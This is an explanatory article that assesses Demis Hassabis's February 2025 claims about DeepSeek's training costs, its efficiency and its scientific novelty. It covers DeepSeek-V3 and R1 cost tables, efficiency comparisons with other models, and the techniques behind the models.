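# Demis Hassabis's February 2025 Judgment of DeepSeek's Cost and Novelty

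## What Hassabis said in Paris, and what he was answering

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. The hedge fund High-Flyer finances it, and High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that answers questions and writes text and code. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download either model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, while American companies were spending billions on AI. In the last week of January, that figure contributed to a one-day loss in market value at the chipmaker Nvidia that was larger than any other company on Wall Street had ever suffered.

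Two weeks later, in Paris on 9 and 10 February 2025, Demis Hassabis called DeepSeek's work probably the best he had seen from China. He also said that DeepSeek's cost claims were exaggerated and that the work contained no new scientific advance. These claims are of different kinds, and some could be right while others were wrong. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google and its parent Alphabet. He is now the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

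### The models and how DeepSeek made them

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, or token. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took up nearly all the computing time in the final training run.

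V3 uses a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many sub-networks, the "experts", and a router, which is also trained, sends each token to only a few of them. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, in addition to shared experts that process every token. Out of 671 billion parameters, 37 billion are active at a time, about one-eighteenth of the model. This design allows the model to be very large while keeping the computation for each token small.

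Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model tries answers, and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. DeepSeek first used this method alone, without worked examples to imitate, to turn the base version of V3 into an experimental model, R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero produced sixteen answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer in the required format, regardless of the reasoning. R1-Zero solved hard problems but was difficult to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training.

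Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other's abilities with less training than it would otherwise need. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models. It distilled R1 into several smaller ones, and it had already used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning. The practice becomes contentious when the outputs come from a competitor's model without the competitor's consent, which is the use Hassabis had in mind.

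### How the six million dollars reached the stock market

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies GPU hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) by an assumed rental price to get $5.576 million for the official training of V3, excluding earlier research and experiments. News reports repeated the figure but changed what it covered. CNBC Africa's *How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance* described it as what the model took "to build". An Agence France-Presse story, which ran as Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), said DeepSeek claimed to have spent only $5.6 million "developing its model". In January 2025, TIME gave the sum for R1, although DeepSeek had published it for V3.

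Developing an AI model can cost far more than training it, because development also includes the failed attempts, the staff and the machines. In ordinary English, "training", "building" and "developing" mean nearly the same thing, so a reader of the January headlines could easily conclude that catching up with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cost $6 million.

Investors seem to have feared that if good models needed little computing, the world would need fewer chips, fewer data centres and less power. By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and technology shares fell around the world. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* that Nvidia lost just under 17%, or $593 billion of market value, more than twice the previous one-day record, which was also Nvidia's.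 The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and Alphabet 4.2%. Shares in power companies also fell, some by more than a fifth, because they had risen on the expectation that AI data centres would need vast amounts of electricity. Some in the market thought this an over-reaction. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager whose firm held almost a million Nvidia shares, told Carew and colleagues that he saw the sell-off as a chance to buy.

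By the time Hassabis spoke, a much larger story had grown up around DeepSeek's own account of its models. In that story, cheap Chinese models had made the spending plans of companies like his look foolish. His remarks do not always make clear whether he was answering DeepSeek's account or the larger story.

### Three occasions in one week

On Sunday 9 February Hassabis spoke at an event that Google hosted in Paris ahead of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on AI policy. The fullest account is a CNBC report that NBC Miami published as *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*. Hassabis called DeepSeek's model "an impressive piece of work" and "probably the best work I've seen come out of China". He said it showed that DeepSeek could do "extremely good engineering" and that it "changes things on a geopolitical scale". But he also said that "despite the hype, there's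 no actual new scientific advance" and that DeepSeek was using "known techniques".

Google claims credit for some of the techniques DeepSeek used. In its 2023 announcement that it was merging its two main AI teams into Google DeepMind under Hassabis, Google listed distillation, deep reinforcement learning and the transformer (the network design underlying modern language models, including V3) among the teams' joint accomplishments.

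Hassabis said on the Sunday that the hype around DeepSeek was "exaggerated a little bit". He also said that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash models, which had just gone on general release, were more efficient than DeepSeek's model.

Hassabis made sharper remarks the next day, Monday 10 February, in an interview with Bloomberg Television at the summit. *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) reports that he called the notion that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". The company, he said, "seems to have only reported the cost of the final training round", a fraction of the total. BGR's *Google AI Chief Says DeepSeek's $6 Million Claim Is 'Exaggerated'* has a longer quotation, in which he first praises the model and the team, then says that "a lot of the claims" are exaggerated and a little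 misleading, giving cost as the first example. In this version, his criticism is broader than in the headlines and comes with more praise.

He then denied that DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI. He said Google saw no "new silver bullet technologies" in its work and that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve". That curve tracks how the computing needed for a given level of capability falls as methods and chips improve, so a model built today should cost less than an equally good one built a year ago. A cheap model is therefore surprising only if it is much cheaper than the trend predicts, and Hassabis was saying that DeepSeek's was not. He said Gemini did better on performance for the cost, both in training and in general, but "we just don't talk about it very much."

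He also said that DeepSeek seemed "to have relied on some Western models to distill from", but gave no specifics. Bloomberg had already reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group with ties to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data through distillation, and OpenAI had said that Chinese companies "and others" were constantly trying to distill leading American models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

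Hassabis discussed DeepSeek a third time at a Google staff meeting in Paris on the Wednesday. He did not intend these remarks for the public, but CNBC obtained the audio. According to NBC Philadelphia's *Google AI chief tells employees company has 'all the ingredients'*, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, read out a question about what Google should learn from DeepSeek and passed it to Hassabis. His answer closely followed his Monday interview and in places went further. He said that the reported cost was "only a tiny fraction" of the total and that DeepSeek had probably used much more hardware than it let on. (American authorities were by then looking into whether the company had got round the US chip ban by buying through Singapore.) He also repeated his point about Western models and his praise for DeepSeek, calling it "the best team I think I've seen come out of China" and "something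 to be taken seriously". That he told his own staff much the same as he had said on camera is some evidence that he meant it, though he also had reason to reassure staff who were worried about a rival.

### A competitor's opinion

Hassabis had an obvious interest in the matter, because he ran a direct competitor of DeepSeek and his parent company had just committed to heavy spending rather than DeepSeek's low-cost approach. On Tuesday 4 February, the week before Paris, Alphabet announced $75 billion in capital spending for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Wall Street had expected about $58 billion, according to RTÉ. The shares fell 9% in extended trading, partly because cloud revenue had also missed its target, and analysts pressed Pichai on whether such spending still made sense after DeepSeek.

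Alphabet's new budget was more than 13,000 times the figure in DeepSeek's report. The comparison is hardly fair, because the budget covered a year's investment in data centres that serve many products, while DeepSeek's figure covered a single training run for one model. But investors were asking Alphabet about the two together, and the company needed to give them an answer.

Much of what Hassabis said in Paris was already in Pichai's answer on that Tuesday's earnings call. Pichai called DeepSeek "a tremendous team", Data Center Dynamics reported, and told investors that the Gemini 2.0 Flash models were among the most efficient anywhere, "including compared to DeepSeek's V3 and R1", according to CRN's *Google Q4 2024 Earnings*. Hassabis was therefore repeating a company position on efficiency. His remarks about the final training run, the lack of new science and the Western models went beyond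 Pichai's reported comments and drew more on his own standing as a researcher.

Hassabis may still have been right, and he knew things that outsiders did not, above all what it costs to train a model like Gemini. But his word alone should carry little weight on cost and efficiency, because Alphabet had money at stake on both. His praise is easier to believe, since a chief executive gains less by admiring a rival.

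### The claims

Hassabis's remarks contain six claims. Some can be checked, and others depend on how a word is defined.

1. DeepSeek's work is probably the best to have come out of China. Test scores from early 2025 can check this if "work" means the models. On the Monday and the Wednesday Hassabis said "team" instead, and that is much harder to measure.

2. The cost that DeepSeek reported is only a fraction of the total. This is a plain claim of fact. DeepSeek published what it had counted, and outsiders can estimate the rest. Whether anyone "exaggerated" is less plain, because it depends on whether the word applies to DeepSeek's own statement or to the version in the press.

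3. DeepSeek is on the efficiency curve. Researchers who measure how fast the cost of a given capability falls can compare V3 with the trend. They have to settle first how to measure capability, and how far from the line a model must lie before it counts as an "outlier".

4. Gemini is more efficient than DeepSeek. Outsiders can compare the prices that the two companies charge and the scores that their models reach. They cannot do the same for training, because Google does not publish what Gemini costs to train. There is also some doubt about which Gemini he meant: on the Sunday it was 2.0 Flash, on the Monday simply "Gemini".

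5. DeepSeek's work contains no new scientific advance. More than any of the others, this one hangs on a definition. The origin of each technique is a matter of record, but people can agree on all of that history and still disagree about whether a new combination of known methods, or the first success with one at very large scale, is science or engineering.

6. DeepSeek relied on Western models. Either it trained on their outputs or it did not, so this is a question of fact. The best evidence, however, lies in DeepSeek's training data and in the usage records of American companies, and Hassabis produced none of it. "Relied" also leaves open how much difference any such outputs made.

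## What DeepSeek's cost figures count, and whether they were exaggerated

The number Hassabis objected to comes from a table in the introduction of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, made to comply with US export rules. The table divides the GPU hours among three stages of training and assumes a rent of $2 per GPU hour. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a similar table for R1 in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

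| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

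DeepSeek measured the GPU hours and calculated the dollar cost from an assumed rental price. At $1.50 per GPU hour, V3 would have cost $4.2 million, and at $3 it would have cost $8.4 million.

Just after giving the V3 total, DeepSeek said that it excluded the costs of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see what it contributes.) This exclusion was easy to find. Fortune (2025) reported on 27 January, two weeks before Hassabis spoke in Paris, that the investor Gavin Baker had quoted it and called a $6 million price tag for R1 wildly misleading.

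DeepSeek's wording made its figure easy to misread. The abstract refers to V3's "full training" and the introduction to "our total training costs". The caption of the cost table gives the assumed rental price but doesn't mention the excluded costs, so anyone who copied only the table missed that warning. The 5,000 GPU hours listed for post-training also look far too few to include making the R1-series model used to teach V3 to reason, though including it would add little to the total. Still, DeepSeek never claimed that developing its system cost $5.576 million. That claim came from the press, and Hassabis was right to call it "exaggerated and a little bit misleading". But when he added that DeepSeek "seems to have only reported" the final training round, he made it sound as if he had discovered an omission, although DeepSeek had published the limitation itself.

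### Checking the reported hours

In January 2025, some people went further and suspected that DeepSeek had under-reported even the final training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, checked this by calculating how much computation the run needed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the model. Only V3's 37 billion active parameters count, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴.

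An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision DeepSeek used. At that speed, the reported pre-training hours would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek achieved about 23% of that maximum, which is believable. If it had hidden half its hours, the true share would be about 11%, a poor result for a team whose engineering even Hassabis praised.

Epoch found no evidence of under-reporting. It thought the reported hours were, if anything, high, and it attributed the high cost of the run to traffic between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel to eight experts in layer after layer. Epoch calculated that this first step alone could take more than 11 days if all the data went over the slower network between machines, and training needs several more transfers of the same kind. Without countermeasures,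 communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek carried out transfers and calculations at the same time and kept much of the traffic on faster local links, but its chips still spent much of their time below full speed.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, pointed out a limit of this check that same month. Outsiders can download V3 and count its parameters, but they cannot count the tokens DeepSeek trained it on. If DeepSeek used more text than it reported, the hours it reported would also be too low.

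A later estimate partly avoids this problem. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a rule of thumb of twenty tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3 without relying on DeepSeek's count. Its formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU hours, roughly a tenth below what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The rule was developed for models that use all their parameters on every token, so some of the agreement may be luck. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) repeats the figure of 2,048 H800s, but it also comes from DeepSeek, so it isn't independent evidence. The $5.576 million is probably an honest figure for what it covers.

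### What R1 added

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not publish the cost of the extra training. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that this was "not an accident". They believed that reinforcement learning on this scale, and generating the data for it, took so much computing that publishing the cost would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than it had suggested.

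Epoch expected a much smaller figure, about $1 million for everything between V3 and R1. It based this estimate on the number of training steps and the average length of R1-Zero's answers, and guessed the rest from DeepSeek's earlier work. Epoch thought the estimate was as likely to be too high as too low.

DeepSeek eventually gave a figure of $294,000, less than a third of Epoch's guess. Epoch had assumed, for instance, that DeepSeek generated 64 answers to each question, but it generated 16. According to DeepSeek, training took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1 on 512 H800s. That is less than twelve days in total, on a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. This is strong evidence against SemiAnalysis's theory. The figure is DeepSeek's own, and journal reviewers do not audit a data centre's logs, but Epoch had concluded eight months earlier, without inside information,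 that the cost was small.

Like the V3 figure, the R1 figure leaves out the preparation. DeepSeek wrote that it first experimented with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the table does not include those hours. SemiAnalysis may therefore have been partly right that R1 took more computing than DeepSeek showed, but not about the training itself.

News reports soon treated the new figure, like the old one, as the full cost of the model. A Reuters story on CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1 and cited a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training "foundational" models had cost much more than $100 million. The story left out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. It also missed R1-Zero and so gave R1's training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to only $82,000. ITPro's *DeepSeek's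 R1 model training costs pour cold water* says training cost $294,000 "all told", although its next paragraph mentions another $6 million or so for the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report, explains the sum correctly in the text, but its subheading says DeepSeek made the model for $300,000.

Nobody could have trained R1 for $294,000 without already having V3. The combined training cost of V3 and R1, $5.87 million, is therefore the figure to compare with the cost of training a complete American model.

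### The cost of the whole programme

Hassabis told his staff that the reported cost was "only a tiny fraction" of the total. The size of that fraction depends on what the total includes. In the largest published estimate, from SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs.

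They also believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The Hopper generation also includes the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, so 50,000 Hoppers are much less powerful than 50,000 H100s.

The $5.6 million and $1.6 billion figures cover different costs, so the nearly 300-fold gap between them is poor evidence that DeepSeek understated its costs. The $5.6 million is the cost of renting chips for V3's final training run, while the $1.6 billion is the cost of buying a whole fleet, which DeepSeek shares with the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to SemiAnalysis, the two companies use the chips for trading, research, answering users' questions and training other models. V3's final run would have taken up only about 3% of the hours that 10,000 H800s can supply in a year.

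SemiAnalysis also did not disclose the sources for its estimate, and which chips DeepSeek has is disputed. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, which the US had banned from sale to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

Other companies' accounts are a better guide to what the cost of a final run leaves out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. For OpenAI, they used Epoch's earlier estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers much closer to DeepSeek in size, and had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final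 runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

These estimates are very uncertain. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million.

If DeepSeek was like these companies, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 implies roughly $26 million to $61 million of research computing behind the two models. Staff costs would be extra. SemiAnalysis put the number of staff at about 150, with reported offers of more than $1.3 million for promising candidates. This is a rough extrapolation, since the shares cover each company's whole output over a year and DeepSeek has published no such accounts. But it supports Hassabis's main point that the final run was a fraction of the total, probably between a tenth and a quarter of the computing cost, before counting staff. That fraction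 is "tiny" only if the total includes the whole fleet.

However, cost figures for American companies' final training runs leave out the same things. The January headlines were misleading because they compared the cost of DeepSeek's final run with American companies' entire budgets.

### V3 and the efficiency curve

Comparing one final run with another also makes it possible to test Hassabis's claim that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", for which he gave no numbers. Amodei had made the same argument with numbers two weeks earlier in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. SemiAnalysis used the same rate for improvements in methods alone. At that rate, matching a model seven months older should take 4^(−7/12), or about 45%, of its computing.

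The table below compares V3 with four earlier models. GPT-4o is OpenAI's general model of May 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that its training took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The two Llama models are Meta's. The larger one's figure comes from GPU hours that the software developer Simon Willison compared, and the smaller one's comes from Epoch. Amodei said only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, taken here as $20 million to $40 million.

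| Earlier model | Months before V3 | Share of its computing needed to match it, on trend | Share V3 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 | 45% | 7–33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 40% | about 50%, with much better results |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7–10 | 31–45% | 14–28% (of cost) |

Taken at face value, the figures put V3 ahead of the trend when compared with GPT-4o and far ahead when compared with the larger Llama, but neither comparison is decisive. Epoch's figure for GPT-4o's computing is an outside estimate whose high end is five times its low end, and some of that computing may have gone to images and sound, which V3 does not handle. Meta's models are well documented but may have been inefficient for their time. Epoch attributed the smaller Llama's weak result to its lack of design improvements that V3 had.

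The comparison with Claude is the most interesting because Amodei knew what his own model had cost. He argued that V3 was worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a model only as good as V3 should have cost half as much to train. With a normal year's fall in costs as well, V3 could be eight times cheaper than those models and still be "on trend". Since it was not eight times cheaper than Claude, he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

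His arithmetic slightly favors his own argument. He counted the fall in costs up to late January 2025, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, seven to ten months after Claude by his own estimate. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time. With his factor of two for quality, the expected reduction is a factor of 4.5 to 6.3, not eight. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Claude had cost between $25 million and $35 million, which roughly fits "a few $10M's".

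So V3 looks ordinary by Anthropic's figures only if the factor of two is included. Without it, the same calculation puts V3 somewhat ahead of the trend. DeepSeek's own tests showed V3 roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while Amodei found Claude much better at tasks such as practical coding. Much of the disagreement about efficiency is therefore about how good V3 was. Amodei also had the same commercial reasons as Hassabis to play DeepSeek down, and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

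Whether DeepSeek was at the front of the cost curve also depends on which models define the curve. Patel and colleagues agreed that falling costs were normal but added that DeepSeek had reached this combination of cost and ability first. Amodei also acknowledged that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese. If so, DeepSeek was at the front, even if costs would have fallen that far anyway. Epoch disagreed, and guessed that leading American companies were still about six months ahead in efficiency with models whose details they kept private.

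Hassabis's claim is defensible, but outsiders cannot confirm it. V3 may have been several times more efficient than the trend or no better than it. None of these comparisons shows a gain nearly as large as the one in the popular story, in which DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

### Was Gemini more efficient?

Hassabis said that Gemini beat DeepSeek on performance for the cost, both in training and in general. An outsider could check the training claim in a few minutes by repeating Epoch's calculation with Gemini's GPU hours, or their equivalent on Google's own chips, or else with its active parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on. Google does not publish these figures, so nobody outside the company could check his comparison, whereas others could challenge DeepSeek's number because DeepSeek had published it.

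Some indirect evidence supports Hassabis on the cost of running the models. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, and that it was considerably cheaper to use and beat R1 on reported tests. However, Google reported only three tests, and "cheaper" refers to the price customers paid.

Prices are weak evidence of efficiency because they include whatever profit or loss the seller chooses. R1 cost users $2.20 per million tokens of output and OpenAI's comparable model o1 cost $60, but Epoch attributed most of that gap to OpenAI's profit margin. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers and that Google probably was not, which would make Google's lower price more impressive. Like Epoch's view, this was an outsider's judgment. Even the price of a single model can vary widely. In January 2025 DeepSeek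 was selling V3 output for about $0.30 per million tokens, discounted from a full price of $1.10.

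## Whether DeepSeek's work contained a new scientific advance

Hassabis said in Paris that DeepSeek's work contained no new scientific advance, but he did not say what would count as one. The strictest meaning is a new principle on the scale of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A looser meaning is a new method good enough for other laboratories to adopt. A new experimental finding can also be an advance, even if every method behind it is old. Hassabis's remark the next day about "silver bullet technologies" suggests that he had the strictest meaning in mind. But he also said that DeepSeek used "known techniques", which would rule out new methods too.

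### Where V3's methods came from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits earlier work for much of the model. V3's mixture-of-experts design, like the transformer, comes from earlier work at Google, where Noam Shazeer and colleagues published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017 and the team behind GShard later built on the idea. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens at each point instead of one, a method it adapted from a 2024 proposal by Gloeckle and colleagues.

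| Part of V3 | Earlier work | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Nothing to the basic design |
| Mixture of experts | Google, from 2017 | Smaller experts, plus one that processes every token |
| Balancing the experts | A penalty for imbalance, as in GShard | An adjustable bias that replaces most of the penalty |
| Latent attention | Standard attention, part of the transformer | The method itself, published with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024 |
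| Multi-token prediction | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting the extra token in sequence, at a larger scale |
| 8-bit training | Several research groups | Finer scaling of the numbers, at a larger scale |

The balancing method solves an old problem, which is that a router may send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, it slightly lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underloaded ones. DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free" because it needs no penalty, although V3 kept a very small one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

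Training with 8-bit numbers can in theory double the speed of 16-bit training. But an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so if one extreme value sets the scale for a large table of numbers, the ordinary values lose most of their precision. DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scales and added up intermediate results at higher precision. When it tried this on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

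DeepSeek says that V3 was the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model. But Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American laboratories had been training this way "for some time". Both statements can be true if those laboratories kept their results private and DeepSeek was the first to publish.

Nothing in the table is a new principle on the scale of the transformer, so Hassabis was right in the strictest sense, though few papers from any laboratory since 2017 would meet that standard.

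### Latent attention

The phrase "known techniques" fits latent attention least well. When a language model writes, each new token has to draw on the earlier ones. In every layer, V3 does this with 128 attention heads working in parallel. For each earlier token, each head needs a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its information. Both are lists of 128 numbers, and models store them to avoid calculating them again for every new token. With standard attention, V3 would have to store this many numbers per token in each layer:

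128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 32,768

All of these come from the 7,168 numbers that represent the token in that layer, so they contain a lot of repetition. In latent attention, the model learns to compress them into 512 numbers, from which it can compute the keys and values for every head. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position. V3 therefore stores 576 numbers instead of 32,768, a reduction of 98.2%.

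V3 has 61 layers and can handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, storing the keys and values for a text of that length would take about 512 gigabytes with standard attention, more than six H800s can hold. Latent attention needs about 9 gigabytes.

The saving is smaller, though, when latent attention is compared with a method other developers already used to save memory, in which groups of heads share keys and values. If every 16 of V3's heads shared one set, the model would store 2,048 numbers, and latent attention would store 72% fewer. According to Epoch AI, such sharing makes models somewhat worse. Latent attention did better in DeepSeek's tests on V2, but Epoch was unsure how far to trust those tests. Latent attention also requires more calculation when the model works with long texts.

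Patel and colleagues called the technique a "key innovation" and wrote that it had attracted the attention of many leading American laboratories. It was already known by the time Hassabis spoke, but only because DeepSeek had published it the year before. His description is therefore fair if he meant that V3 itself introduced little, but not if he meant DeepSeek's work as a whole.

### How R1-Zero learned

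R1-Zero is the best candidate for a new experimental finding. During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, and simple rules scored them (in programming, by running the code on test cases). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training program then subtracted the group's average score from each response's score and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. It adjusted the model to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely, limiting how far the model could change at once.

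Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0 (leaving format aside). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a correct response has more influence because it is rarer. If all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

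DeepSeek had published this method, group relative policy optimization, in 2024. It simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimization, by removing a second model that predicts how well a response will score. That model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so removing it saves a lot of memory and computing.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. Over 10,400 training steps, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the human participants' average. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. R1-Zero also began to write longer responses, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to do so.

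### AlphaZero and o1

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017. AlphaZero received only the rules of each game, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Like R1-Zero, it learned from success and failure rather than by imitating human examples of good play. If learning this way is R1-Zero's important idea, Hassabis's company had demonstrated it seven years earlier.

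Unlike AlphaZero, R1-Zero started from a model, V3's base model, that had already learned from a vast amount of text, including, by DeepSeek's account, a great deal of written-out reasoning. R1-Zero also trained on problems with known answers, while AlphaZero faced an opponent that improved along with it, so its challenges kept getting harder. A closer precedent is AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which first learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero had shown that the approach would work for reasoning in ordinary language, where there are far more possible responses than moves in a game.

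OpenAI's o1 is a stronger challenge to R1's originality. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. It also showed that o1's results improved with more training and more time to reason. But OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

OpenAI therefore demonstrated the general result first. DeepSeek added a method that others could repeat and evidence that the method succeeded without worked examples. OpenAI may have known that already, as may Google, which had released its own reasoning model before R1. Hassabis may therefore have been right that the techniques were "known" to a few companies, but researchers elsewhere could not build on that private knowledge.

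### Peer review and adoption

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American. By the time *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution" and that other researchers were using its methods to improve existing models and trying to extend those methods beyond mathematics and coding. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "one way or another".

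Sun's estimate is rough, and downloads show popularity more than influence on research. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University provide a more concrete example of adoption. They used DeepSeek's group-comparison method for their experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. If a scientific advance is a new method that others adopt, Hassabis was wrong about DeepSeek's work. But R1 had been out for only three weeks when he spoke, and most of its influence came later.

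### Whether the training created reasoning

Researchers still disagree about what R1-Zero's training achieved. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who also reviewed the *Nature* paper, explained the sceptical view in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. If the base model can already produce the right answer in one of its first 15 or so guesses, training can make that answer the model's first guess without teaching it anything new. He also questioned whether the text R1-Zero writes before its answer shows how it reaches the answer. The scoring rewards everything in a successful response, including detours and dead ends.

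Researchers can test whether training adds new abilities by letting the trained model and its base model try each problem many times. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should do better on the first attempt, but the base model should catch up when both get, say, 128 attempts. Some studies found this pattern on standard mathematics and coding tests, while others found real gains on artificial tasks that barely appeared in the base model's training data.

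Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by controlling everything their models learned. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters each, on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 steps to solve, then applied reinforcement learning. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the models' first-attempt score but not their score over 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised the 128-attempt score by up to 42%, provided the training problems were just beyond what the base model could reliably solve. Training on problems that were much too hard helped little.

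Both sides can therefore be right about different problems. But these models were thousands of times smaller than V3, and the problems were artificial. No one outside DeepSeek can check how much V3's base model had already learned about competition mathematics. The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% measures single attempts, so it does not show how much of the ability was new. The base model solved some of the problems from the start, so part of the rise probably came from making existing ability more reliable. This fits DeepSeek's own conclusion that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

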